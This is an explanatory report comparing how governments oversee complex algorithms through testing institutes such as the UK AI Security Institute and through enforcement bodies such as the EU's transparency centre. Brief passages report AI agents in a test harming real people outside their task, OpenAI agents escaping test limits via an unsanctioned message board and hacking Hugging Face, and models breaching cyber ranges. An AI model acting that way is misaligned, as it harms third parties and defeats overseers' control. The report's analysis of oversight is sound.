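# Technical advisory units and enforcement bodies in the oversight of complex algorithms

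## The bodies compared and the meaning of a credible finding

Governments use two kinds of public institution, technical advisory units and enforcement bodies, to oversee complex algorithms, such as those that rank posts on a social network, estimate a bank's losses or write computer code on request. A technical advisory unit tests and analyses algorithms but cannot itself order changes or impose penalties. An enforcement body can open a case, find a breach of the law and order remedies or fines, or ask a court to do so. The same people can seldom both test an algorithm and act on the result. Some governments keep the testers in a separate institute, some place them inside the agency that enforces the law, and the European Union has given one office both jobs for the most capable AI models.

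### Who does what

Overseeing an algorithm involves four tasks: obtaining access to the system, by asking the company or compelling it; testing the system; deciding whether the company has broken the law; and imposing a remedy, such as a fine, a required change or withdrawal from the market. Testing requires engineers and scientists, while the legal decision requires lawyers and officials who can answer for it in court.

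The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, does only the testing. It calls itself a research organisation within government, and its staff test leading AI systems before companies release them. Companies hand over their models voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could make this compulsory.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) carries out inspections and technical tests to support enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (ECAT, *About ECAT*, 2026). Its scientists belong to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. A different part of the Commission runs the enforcement cases.

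Competition and consumer agencies have hired technologists. The Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) includes data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists and digital forensics staff, according to *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (Hunt, 2022). One of the unit's teams gives technical advice on investigations, according to a CMA (2023) recruitment notice. The CMA's spending records for March 2026 use the heading "Data, Technology and Insight", so the unit may have changed its name. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) launched an Office of Technology in February 2023, partly to support its investigations, as the National Law Review reported. The office's standing is now less clear. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) still shows it, separate from the main bureaus, but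 FTC (2026) testimony to the Senate omitted it from a list of four components that carry out the agency's work.

Bank supervisors have examined algorithms the longest. Large banks may use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold, if the supervisor approves. At the European Central Bank (ECB), an inspection team examines the model, a supervisory team drafts the decision, the Supervisory Board endorses it and the Governing Council adopts it, as the ECB's *Internal model investigations* sets out. According to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks’ capital risk model changes*, newer rules let banks start using material changes to their models shortly after applying, so approval no longer always comes first.

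The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to holding all four tasks. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the Office may evaluate a general-purpose model and the Commission may demand access to it, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or make it withdraw a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* nonetheless describes technical talks with the developer as the Office's first choice.

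| Body | Who tests | How testers get access | Who decides on a breach | Who imposes a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff | Developers consent | Nobody: the UK has no frontier AI statute | Nobody |
| ECAT (EU) | Its own scientists | Through the Commission's legal powers | European Commission | European Commission |
| CMA DaTA unit (UK) | Unit staff, alongside case teams | Through the CMA's legal powers | CMA or a court | CMA or a court |
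| FTC technologists (US) | Office of Technology staff, alongside lawyers | Through the FTC's legal powers | FTC commissioners or a court | FTC commissioners or a court |
| Bank model specialists (ECB) | Inspection team | Banks must open the model to inspectors | ECB governing bodies, on a supervisory team's draft | ECB |
| EU AI Office | Office staff or outside experts | Commission request, with fines for refusal | European Commission | European Commission |

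Of these bodies, AISI is the only tester that depends on a company's consent. The technologists at ECAT, the CMA and the FTC have no compulsory powers of their own, but they work for institutions that do. Separation, meaning the distance in organisation, management and budget between testers and decision-makers, also exists within single institutions. At the ECB, for example, the inspectors who examine a bank's model do not adopt the decision about it.

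### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract, answer a chemistry question and operate other programs for hours without supervision. Its developer trains it on enormous quantities of text and other data instead of programming each ability, so even the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards can stop it.

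AISI published a good example on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for security practice) modelled as a fictional company with valuable research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. Each model started on one machine with no login details for the company's Windows systems. It had to recover the hash, a scrambled form, of the administrator's password for the research section. AISI gave it only that objective and had planted no weakness for it to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

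AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two newer models can compromise a fairly secure network without human help. This finding about ability does not mean that a member of the public could do the same with OpenAI's product, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It also does not establish how the models would perform against a well-defended company, because no security staff were watching the network, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and Zero Energy lacked the cloud services that most real organisations rely on. Zorz notes that a mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

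### Five tests of a credible finding

A credible finding is a technical conclusion that passes five tests: adequate access, competence, independence, checkability and consequence. A correct conclusion does little for public oversight if nobody outside the company can check it or if nobody has to respond to it.

Access is adequate when testers can examine the relevant system in the relevant condition. Suppose AISI had tried Zero Energy only on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the model had refused to take part. A report that the model could not break into such a network would have rested on inadequate access, because the refusal would have been evidence of the model's safeguards, not its ability. Testers can also lose access altogether. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House asked the two companies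 in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that it dropped the request in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days. Any conclusion about an unreleased model that AISI did not have in those days would have rested on older models or on the company's word.

Competence includes interpreting a test's results as well as building the test. In April 2026 AISI tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial plant. The model failed, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* declines to conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. That caution proved sound when a later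 version of the same model cleared both of AISI's ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A success shows that a model has an ability under the conditions of the test, but a failure may reflect a small budget, poor tools or an obstacle unrelated to the question.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale. This finding was not independent, because a company that grades its own product has an interest in the grade. AISI's results support the rating, as Constantin reports, and there is no sign that OpenAI got it wrong, but outsiders would have had no reason to accept a reassuring rating on the same terms. Hired experts raise a milder form of the problem. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires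 officials who appoint an outside evaluator to take into account any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

Checkability means that others can inspect the work or repeat it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it restricted access and launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration but could not run the tests themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had to rely on public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. AISI's Zero Energy result is easier to check, though not fully checkable. The institute published a long technical report that disclosed the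 work's faults, but an outside laboratory cannot easily repeat the work because it would need a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off.

A finding has consequence when someone must respond to it. AISI's findings often lead to changes, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies using them to strengthen safeguards. But if AISI judges a model's safeguards too weak and the developer disagrees, the developer is free to release the model anyway, and the finding fails the fifth test however good the science. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

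### Why frontier models are harder to test

A ranking algorithm has one job, which is to put posts, products or search results in order. An inspector can ask which items it promotes and to whom, and that question stays the same even if the platform adjusts the algorithm every week. A bank's risk model is even narrower. It produces numbers, and the ECB's inspectors can compare its past predictions with what then happened, a procedure called back-testing.

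Frontier models change faster than the tests used to evaluate them. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. AISI then built harder simulated networks, known as ranges, and a model completed the hardest one the first time it was used. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A finding about one version may be a poor guide to the version on sale a few months later, and the test that produced it may no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

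Frontier models also have general abilities, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee contrasts with conventional tools that perform a specific task. Nobody can test everything a frontier model might do, so testers must choose what to test. AISI's research areas include cyber attacks, the manipulation of people and whether a model could evade attempts to control it. Finding no problems in one area provides no evidence about the others.

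Finally, the worst harms have no track record, so supervisors cannot compare a model's predicted catastrophes with actual ones. Banking differs in degree, since banks also have little data on severe crises but can learn from decades of ordinary defaults. Evaluators of frontier models have to rely on simulations, and it is uncertain how closely these resemble real conditions.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave AI agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its evaluation work about the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Inspectors of ranking algorithms or bank models rarely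 have to worry that the system will act on its own during the inspection.

### Where the defenders disagree

Defenders of the different structures disagree on three points. The most immediate is access, and whether legal compulsion gets testers further into a model than goodwill does or loses them the cooperation that makes the access useful. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among ten gaps in the UK's framework. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his reason, which is that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislates alone. His government's position is not entirely settled, since Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign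 AI firms*, reported in October that it had tabled a clause allowing it to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

It remains in dispute whether separating testers from the enforcer protects their judgement or only changes whom they have to please. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should become a separate technical body and never a regulator, because regulating would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent source of advice. But an institute that needs companies' consent has its own reasons to avoid offending them.

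The last disagreement is about legal safeguards and the time they take. A company that faces a penalty has the right to contest the evidence. In the EU procedure for AI models, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and open its file, within limits that protect business secrets. These safeguards make errors less likely but delay the final decision, and developers replace their models within months. The Commission may order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, based on an initial finding of a breach. Whether a finding can survive legal challenge while the model it concerns is still in use may depend on which body the testers work in, or on the procedure alone.

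## Testing institutes without enforcement powers

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and decided from the start that it would not be a regulator. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, assigned it to test advanced models, research safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The institute would not determine regulation or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. It also would not declare any model safe, since tests might miss some of a model's abilities or fail to prove that its safeguards work. A government of a different party has kept this design, and the United States has a similar institute.

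### The case for testers who cannot punish

A developer that finds something alarming in an unreleased model can often choose whom to tell. If it tells an enforcement body, the information may become evidence against it, so its lawyers will want to disclose only what the law requires. It may tell a research institute more, because the institute cannot open a case. Air accident investigators work on a similar principle, establishing causes and leaving punishment to others. The 2023 paper adds a reason for having such an institute that is specific to this industry. Competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what rival developers can tell one another, and the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between them.

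In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told MPs and peers that AISI was "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment" (transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He had seen no reason to think that redesigning the institute would improve that access, but he promised to keep the question under review. AISI itself claims "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. Its test of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off suggests that the claim is fair, because a developer has to trust a tester a good deal to supply a model without them.

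This record shows that a body without enforcement powers can get deep access, but it is weaker evidence that the lack of powers is the reason. Developers also benefit from the tests, and some of those benefits are hard to buy. According to the 2023 paper, only governments can run certain national security evaluations, which depend on very sensitive knowledge. A company might want that help even from a regulator. There is also no good comparison yet, because the EU AI Office has only had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

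Defenders also argue that a research organisation can hire people a regulator could not. Someone able to test a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one. AISI offers them unreleased models to study, work they can often publish and a lot of computing power. It says it is designed "like a startup in the government". The approach has attracted senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants much tougher rules for developers, agrees that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that the government must protect both.

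The argument about hiring is easy to overstate. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies, yet Narayan told the same February hearing that it had greatly increased its hiring of machine learning engineers. Research institutes can also lose staff. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, appeared before MPs in October as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

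The last argument is that enforcement narrows what a body tests and how it writes up the results, because the body is investigating whether a company has broken a rule. A researcher can study an ability that no law covers and include any doubts in the findings. On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and introduced the warning with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". A prime minister needs to know about that uncertainty when deciding how much to worry, but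 a company's lawyer would use it to contest a fine.

Narayan combined these arguments into a general scheme at the February hearing. AISI studies models and works with developers before release, and existing regulators, such as those for privacy, equality and online safety, enforce the law afterwards. AISI also speaks to Ofcom about what it learns. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could block an AI system before its use. Narayan said the main example that came to mind was a set of conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. She compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, and he replied that it was more like the internet. This left a gap in the scheme, because he had named no regulator that could stop the release of a frontier model if AISI found a dangerous ability in it.

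### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute has no statute of its own, so ministers can reshape it without asking Parliament. In 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Narayan, who took office after the change, explained at the February hearing that the government wanted the institute to give priority to national security.

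The institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, over £15 million for research grants and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces another £500 million from the Budget for a package that covers frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will receive more money, but it is hard to tell how much from the package's total.

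AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, can reach Downing Street directly, as the November letter shows. So can Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI. She was AISI's chief technology officer while also advising the Prime Minister on AI, and in September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). These connections partly make up for AISI's lack of enforcement powers. Developers know that it can take a serious concern to the Prime Minister within a day, though it is less clear what he could do about it.

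AISI gets access to models by agreement with their developers. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither gives AISI a legal right to access a model. AISI publishes its results in reports on individual models, research papers and a general survey, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also gives away many of its testing tools, including Inspect, a program for running evaluations, so outside researchers can use some of its methods even when they lack access to the models it tests.

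The trends report of December 2025 weakens the suspicion that a tester who needs companies' consent will go easy on them. AISI's testers found jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its safeguards, for every system they tried. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded Narayan of this result. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless went on supplying models in 2026. This does not remove the suspicion entirely, because a result that embarrasses every developer equally does less harm to AISI's relations with companies than one that singles out a particular company just before a launch.

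### Claude Mythos Preview, judged from three positions

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a useful test of this form of oversight, because the developer and an outside research group assessed the same system. AISI tested two versions on its 32-step network attack. The earlier version completed it in three of ten attempts and the later version in six, a difference that chance could explain with so few attempts. The later version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, an industrial range that the earlier version had failed, which is better evidence of improvement.

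Anthropic's own judgement that the model was too dangerous for general release was more alarming than AISI's numbers. Such a warning is more believable because the company gives up sales by issuing it, but the warning also advertises how powerful the product is. Epoch AI, a research group, had no stake in the launch but had only public evidence to work from.

AISI had access to the model and no commercial interest in it. Its result is consistent with both Anthropic's alarm and Epoch AI's finding that the model had improved more clearly at exploiting flaws than at finding them. A multi-step attack on a network depends heavily on exploiting weaknesses and reveals little about whether a model can discover new flaws in well-tested software. Together, the three assessments support the conclusion that Mythos Preview was a real advance in carrying out attacks, but that the size of the danger to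 well-defended organisations was unknown. Without AISI, the public would have had only Anthropic's claims and Epoch AI's inference from them. Anthropic itself chose to restrict the model, so the evaluation did not decide what happened to it.

### The American arrangement

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The department called it the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests American developers' models under voluntary agreements. It has also published tests of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers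 to a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", so CAISI's name may have changed again.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 led the administration towards a broader scheme. IT Pro's *Reports* describes how the White House was due to meet leaders from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 4 August to persuade them to submit their technology to security tests. The safeguards were expected to remain voluntary. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it.

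Critics call the framework licensing in practice. A licence is a permission that a company must have before it acts, and no developer formally needs one here. The word would still fit if no developer dared to release a model that had failed or skipped the government's tests. The federal government buys from these companies and can restrict their exports, so it can penalize a company that refuses testing even if the testing agreement mentions no penalty. The criticism gained some support in September, when a request from the White House was enough to interrupt AISI's access to new models. That episode concerned a foreign tester, however, and does not show that CAISI has ever held up a release in the United States.

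The charge is hard to settle when the testing framework is unpublished. A licensing law would set out which models need a licence, what tests they have to pass and how a company can appeal, but outsiders cannot look up the equivalent rules here. If a developer announces that its model has been through government testing, a reader cannot tell whether the tests were demanding, whether the government asked for changes, or whether a rival had to meet the same standard.

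Officials have good reasons to keep some material secret. A detailed test of whether a model can help to build a biological weapon might help someone to build one, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the rules of the scheme, such as which models it applies to, who receives the results and what follows a failure. Secrecy about the rules also undermines the usual defence of testers without powers, that people can judge them by their work. If companies feared a testing body's verdict and nobody could read its rules, the body would have much of a regulator's influence without a regulator's obligation to give reasons.

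Voluntary testing can let companies hide evidence in Britain too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

### The British dispute of 2026

People in the British debate disagree about what should happen after AISI finds a danger, though few doubt its competence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, proposed a dedicated regulator in a report of 13 July, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. The group credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but considered it dependent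 on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action.

The proposal looked more urgent after an incident that month, in which several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard Narayan defend the existing scheme in February, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

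Narayan's view of the technology changed more than his view of the institutions. In February he described AI as "an algorithmic method that is not novel". He later assured Byrne by letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). In a speech on 12 October he spoke of crossing into "the age of super intelligence" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

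On 12 October, Narayan announced that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, create a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. The measures did not include a frontier AI regulator. In his written statement to Parliament, he justified them with a point that his critics could also have made: "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He concluded that the state needed its own expertise, and presented AISI as proof that it had some.

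The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that ministers would look at how to identify and report near misses, and would support AI verification, a new field that checks developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. It also quotes Narayan, who could only appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

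In his speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the comparison to argue that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. Unlike advisers, however, the inspectors could enter mills, and the Act that created them gave them magistrates' powers to punish the owners. The comparison therefore supports the case for a regulator at least as strongly as the case for AISI in its present form.

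The day after the speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from de Zoete, former employees of AI companies, and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It then opened a long-term inquiry, announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November.

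The committee listed the lack of powers to obtain models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment as separate gaps. It also found that developers do not have to report serious incidents or prove that their models are safe before release. The committee believes that a government that answers to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, and that scientists should inform those decisions. Under that principle, AISI could not simply inherit the power to approve models, however good its science. The committee reportedly wants a regulator separate from the institute.

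The directors' letter reached Burnham eleven days later. The passages he read out cover the danger but not the choice of institution. The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. AISI also warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

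The government can cite the institute's blunt advice to the Prime Minister as evidence that it does its job without needing enforcement powers. Critics can cite the same advice to support their existing complaint that the institute can foresee danger but cannot make anyone slow down.

Burnham's response kept to the existing design. He set out four principles for an international agreement. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and he suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. He offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent. In December his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing, but the government's October clause on inspecting AI companies leaves its final position unclear.

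### Powers for the institute, or a regulator beside it

People who say that Britain should "give AISI teeth" may mean turning AISI into the regulator, or keeping it as a research body and creating a regulator alongside it. The Tony Blair Institute opposes regulatory powers for AISI. It would make AISI an arm's-length body (a public body with some independence from ministers) that develops the science of evaluation, promotes international standards and supports outside assessors.

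| Proposal | Supporters | AISI's role | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present design | UK ministers | Tests by consent, advises government and developers | Nobody |
| Make AISI independent of ministers | Tony Blair Institute | Science, standards, support for outside assessors | Nobody, unless another law provides for it |
| Make AISI the regulator | Some campaigners for an AI bill | Tests, monitors and enforces | AISI |
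| Create a regulator beside AISI | Ada Lovelace Institute; reportedly the Commons business committee | Remains a research body | The new regulator |

A Labour writer, in an article reposted by the blogger plawiuk (2025), argues that Parliament should outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and that AISI is "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" for enforcing the ban. There is a practical case for making AISI a regulator even without a ban. Very few people can test a frontier model well, and AISI already employs many of those who work for the British state. If AISI could also act on its findings, no information would be lost between the scientists who discover a danger and the officials who have to respond.

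The Tony Blair Institute objects that regulation would damage AISI's standing as a trusted source of advice. The objection is serious because AISI could lose access to unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which developers now provide at its request. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. A British regulator could restrict what these companies sell in the UK, but it would find it much harder to make them hand over such models.

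The objection is weaker against a power of access alone. Parliament could give AISI a right to obtain models without letting it fine companies or block releases. Developers would then have less to fear from the institute than from a full regulator, although they would still worry about who else might receive their information. Much of the debate overlooks this option because it treats access and punishment as inseparable.

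Supporters of a regulator alongside AISI want to keep the research body's advantages and fix its main weakness, which is that it cannot force a company to engage with it or to act on a serious risk. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that people who think AISI already provides enough protection misread its purpose, which is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government about them. On this view, a regulator would take nothing away from AISI because it would do a job that nobody does now.

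Reynolds's warning about losing access to foreign technology is a prediction about companies' behaviour that is hard to test in advance. It applies to any compulsory scheme, wherever the government puts the testers. Only a separate regulator raises the problem of how much AISI would tell it. If AISI passed on everything it learned, developers would soon treat talking to the institute as talking to the regulator, and the benefit of separation would shrink. If AISI passed on nothing, the regulator would have to build a second testing team from the same small pool of specialists, and the disconnection that the Ada Lovelace Institute complained of would remain.

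The committee's call for evidence of safety before release suggests a way to avoid this problem. A regulator could require developers to submit their own evidence and reject it if it was too weak. AISI could publish methods for judging that evidence without disclosing what companies had told it in confidence. The institute has already begun something similar, though without compulsion. In October it set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and hoped these might later inform formal standards. It stressed that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", but a regulator could adopt such standards and make them binding. The arrangement would still depend on AISI's confidential tests to catch a developer whose evidence looked sound but was wrong, and Parliament would have to decide in advance whether AISI could keep such a finding to itself.

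The companies may be less hostile to compulsion than ministers fear. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken to leading figures in AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. He took those conversations as a case for global rules, which would bind competitors equally. A company could sincerely want global rules and still resist a regulator whose rules applied only in Britain.

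## A scientific centre that assists one enforcer

Unlike AISI, whose testers depend on developers' consent, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) works for an enforcer that can demand data. Its scientists also keep their own research programme. ECAT opened in Seville in April 2023 as part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It assists the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission department that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against very large platforms and search engines. These services each have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

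### The case for a middle course

Scientists who work beside an enforcer do not have to stay on good terms with the companies they study. TikTok cannot end the relationship because it dislikes a test, and it risks a fine if it withholds data the Commission has lawfully demanded. The enforcer also supplies the questions. DG CONNECT's lawyers know which facts a case depends on and can act on the answers, whereas a research institute can spend a year on a careful study that no official needs.

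Keeping the scientists outside the enforcement department also has advantages. The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026) lists research into the long-term effects of algorithms on society alongside inspections and technical tests. Investigators with a heavy caseload would probably drop that research first. According to ECAT, the Joint Research Centre is studying how young people use AI chatbots for emotional support, and its algorithmic transparency researchers have won an award at the leading conference on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Such public research lets outside experts judge the scientists' competence even when their casework is secret.

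ECAT's scientists are less separate from the enforcers than they appear. SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation* described ECAT at its launch as jointly managed by the Joint Research Centre and DG CONNECT. Both belong to the Commission, so the scientists and the enforcers ultimately answer to the same commissioners. Fudzilla reported that officials expected ECAT to find "smoking guns" and help build cases. Scientists given that task may get little credit for showing that an algorithm is harmless.

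### Staff, money and tasks

The 2023 plan was for ECAT to reach 30 to 40 people by the end of that year, with money from the Joint Research Centre's existing budget. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission spent €1 million from a compulsory fee it charges the platforms on ECAT's scientific and technical support for investigations and enforcement policy in 2025. At the Commission's average staff costs, that would pay for about four officials or eight contract staff. If ECAT is anywhere near its planned size, most of its money must come from elsewhere, presumably still the Joint Research Centre.

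ECAT is also a small part of the enforcement effort. In 2025, the supervision funded by platforms' fees cost €42.6 million and occupied the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff. The Commission spent €3.54 million, over three times ECAT's share, on nine outside contracts for technical help with subjects that included recommender systems and the protection of minors. It also recruited 80 people for DSA work, including data scientists, 54 of whom joined DG CONNECT. A technical finding announced by the Commission may therefore have come from ECAT, a contractor or other Commission staff. The Commission spent €15.7 million less than it had forecast, partly because the recruits arrived later than planned, so money was not the main constraint.

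Besides its tests and inspections, ECAT analyses platforms' risk assessments and audits, according to the European Commission's *The cooperation framework under the Digital Services Act*. It also has a cooperation agreement with PEReN, a French government team of data scientists.

### From suspicion to decision

The Commission's investigation of TikTok's "For You" feed illustrates the procedure. Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission suspected that the feed led some users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. According to IT-Online, it opened formal proceedings under Article 66 on 19 February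 2024.

ECAT's scientists rely on DG CONNECT to use its legal powers to gather evidence. Under Article 67, DG CONNECT can request information, and a company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly income or turnover. The Commission sent more than 80 such requests in 2025. Under Article 40, it can demand the data it needs to check compliance and require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. Article 68 lets it interview people who consent. During an inspection under Article 69, officials can demand explanations of an algorithm, and Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms to monitor compliance.

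*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports how officials described the next stage, testing and analysis, to journalists. Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and examined some 20,000 videos, assisted by psychologists, psychiatrists and system design specialists. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They argued that a video about what someone eats in a day may look harmless, but a vulnerable viewer may suffer after seeing hundreds like it.

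One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible, because the case concerns what the feed shows people, which investigators can observe without reading the code. Legal powers still mattered, because TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, and an outsider could not have learned that by watching the feed.

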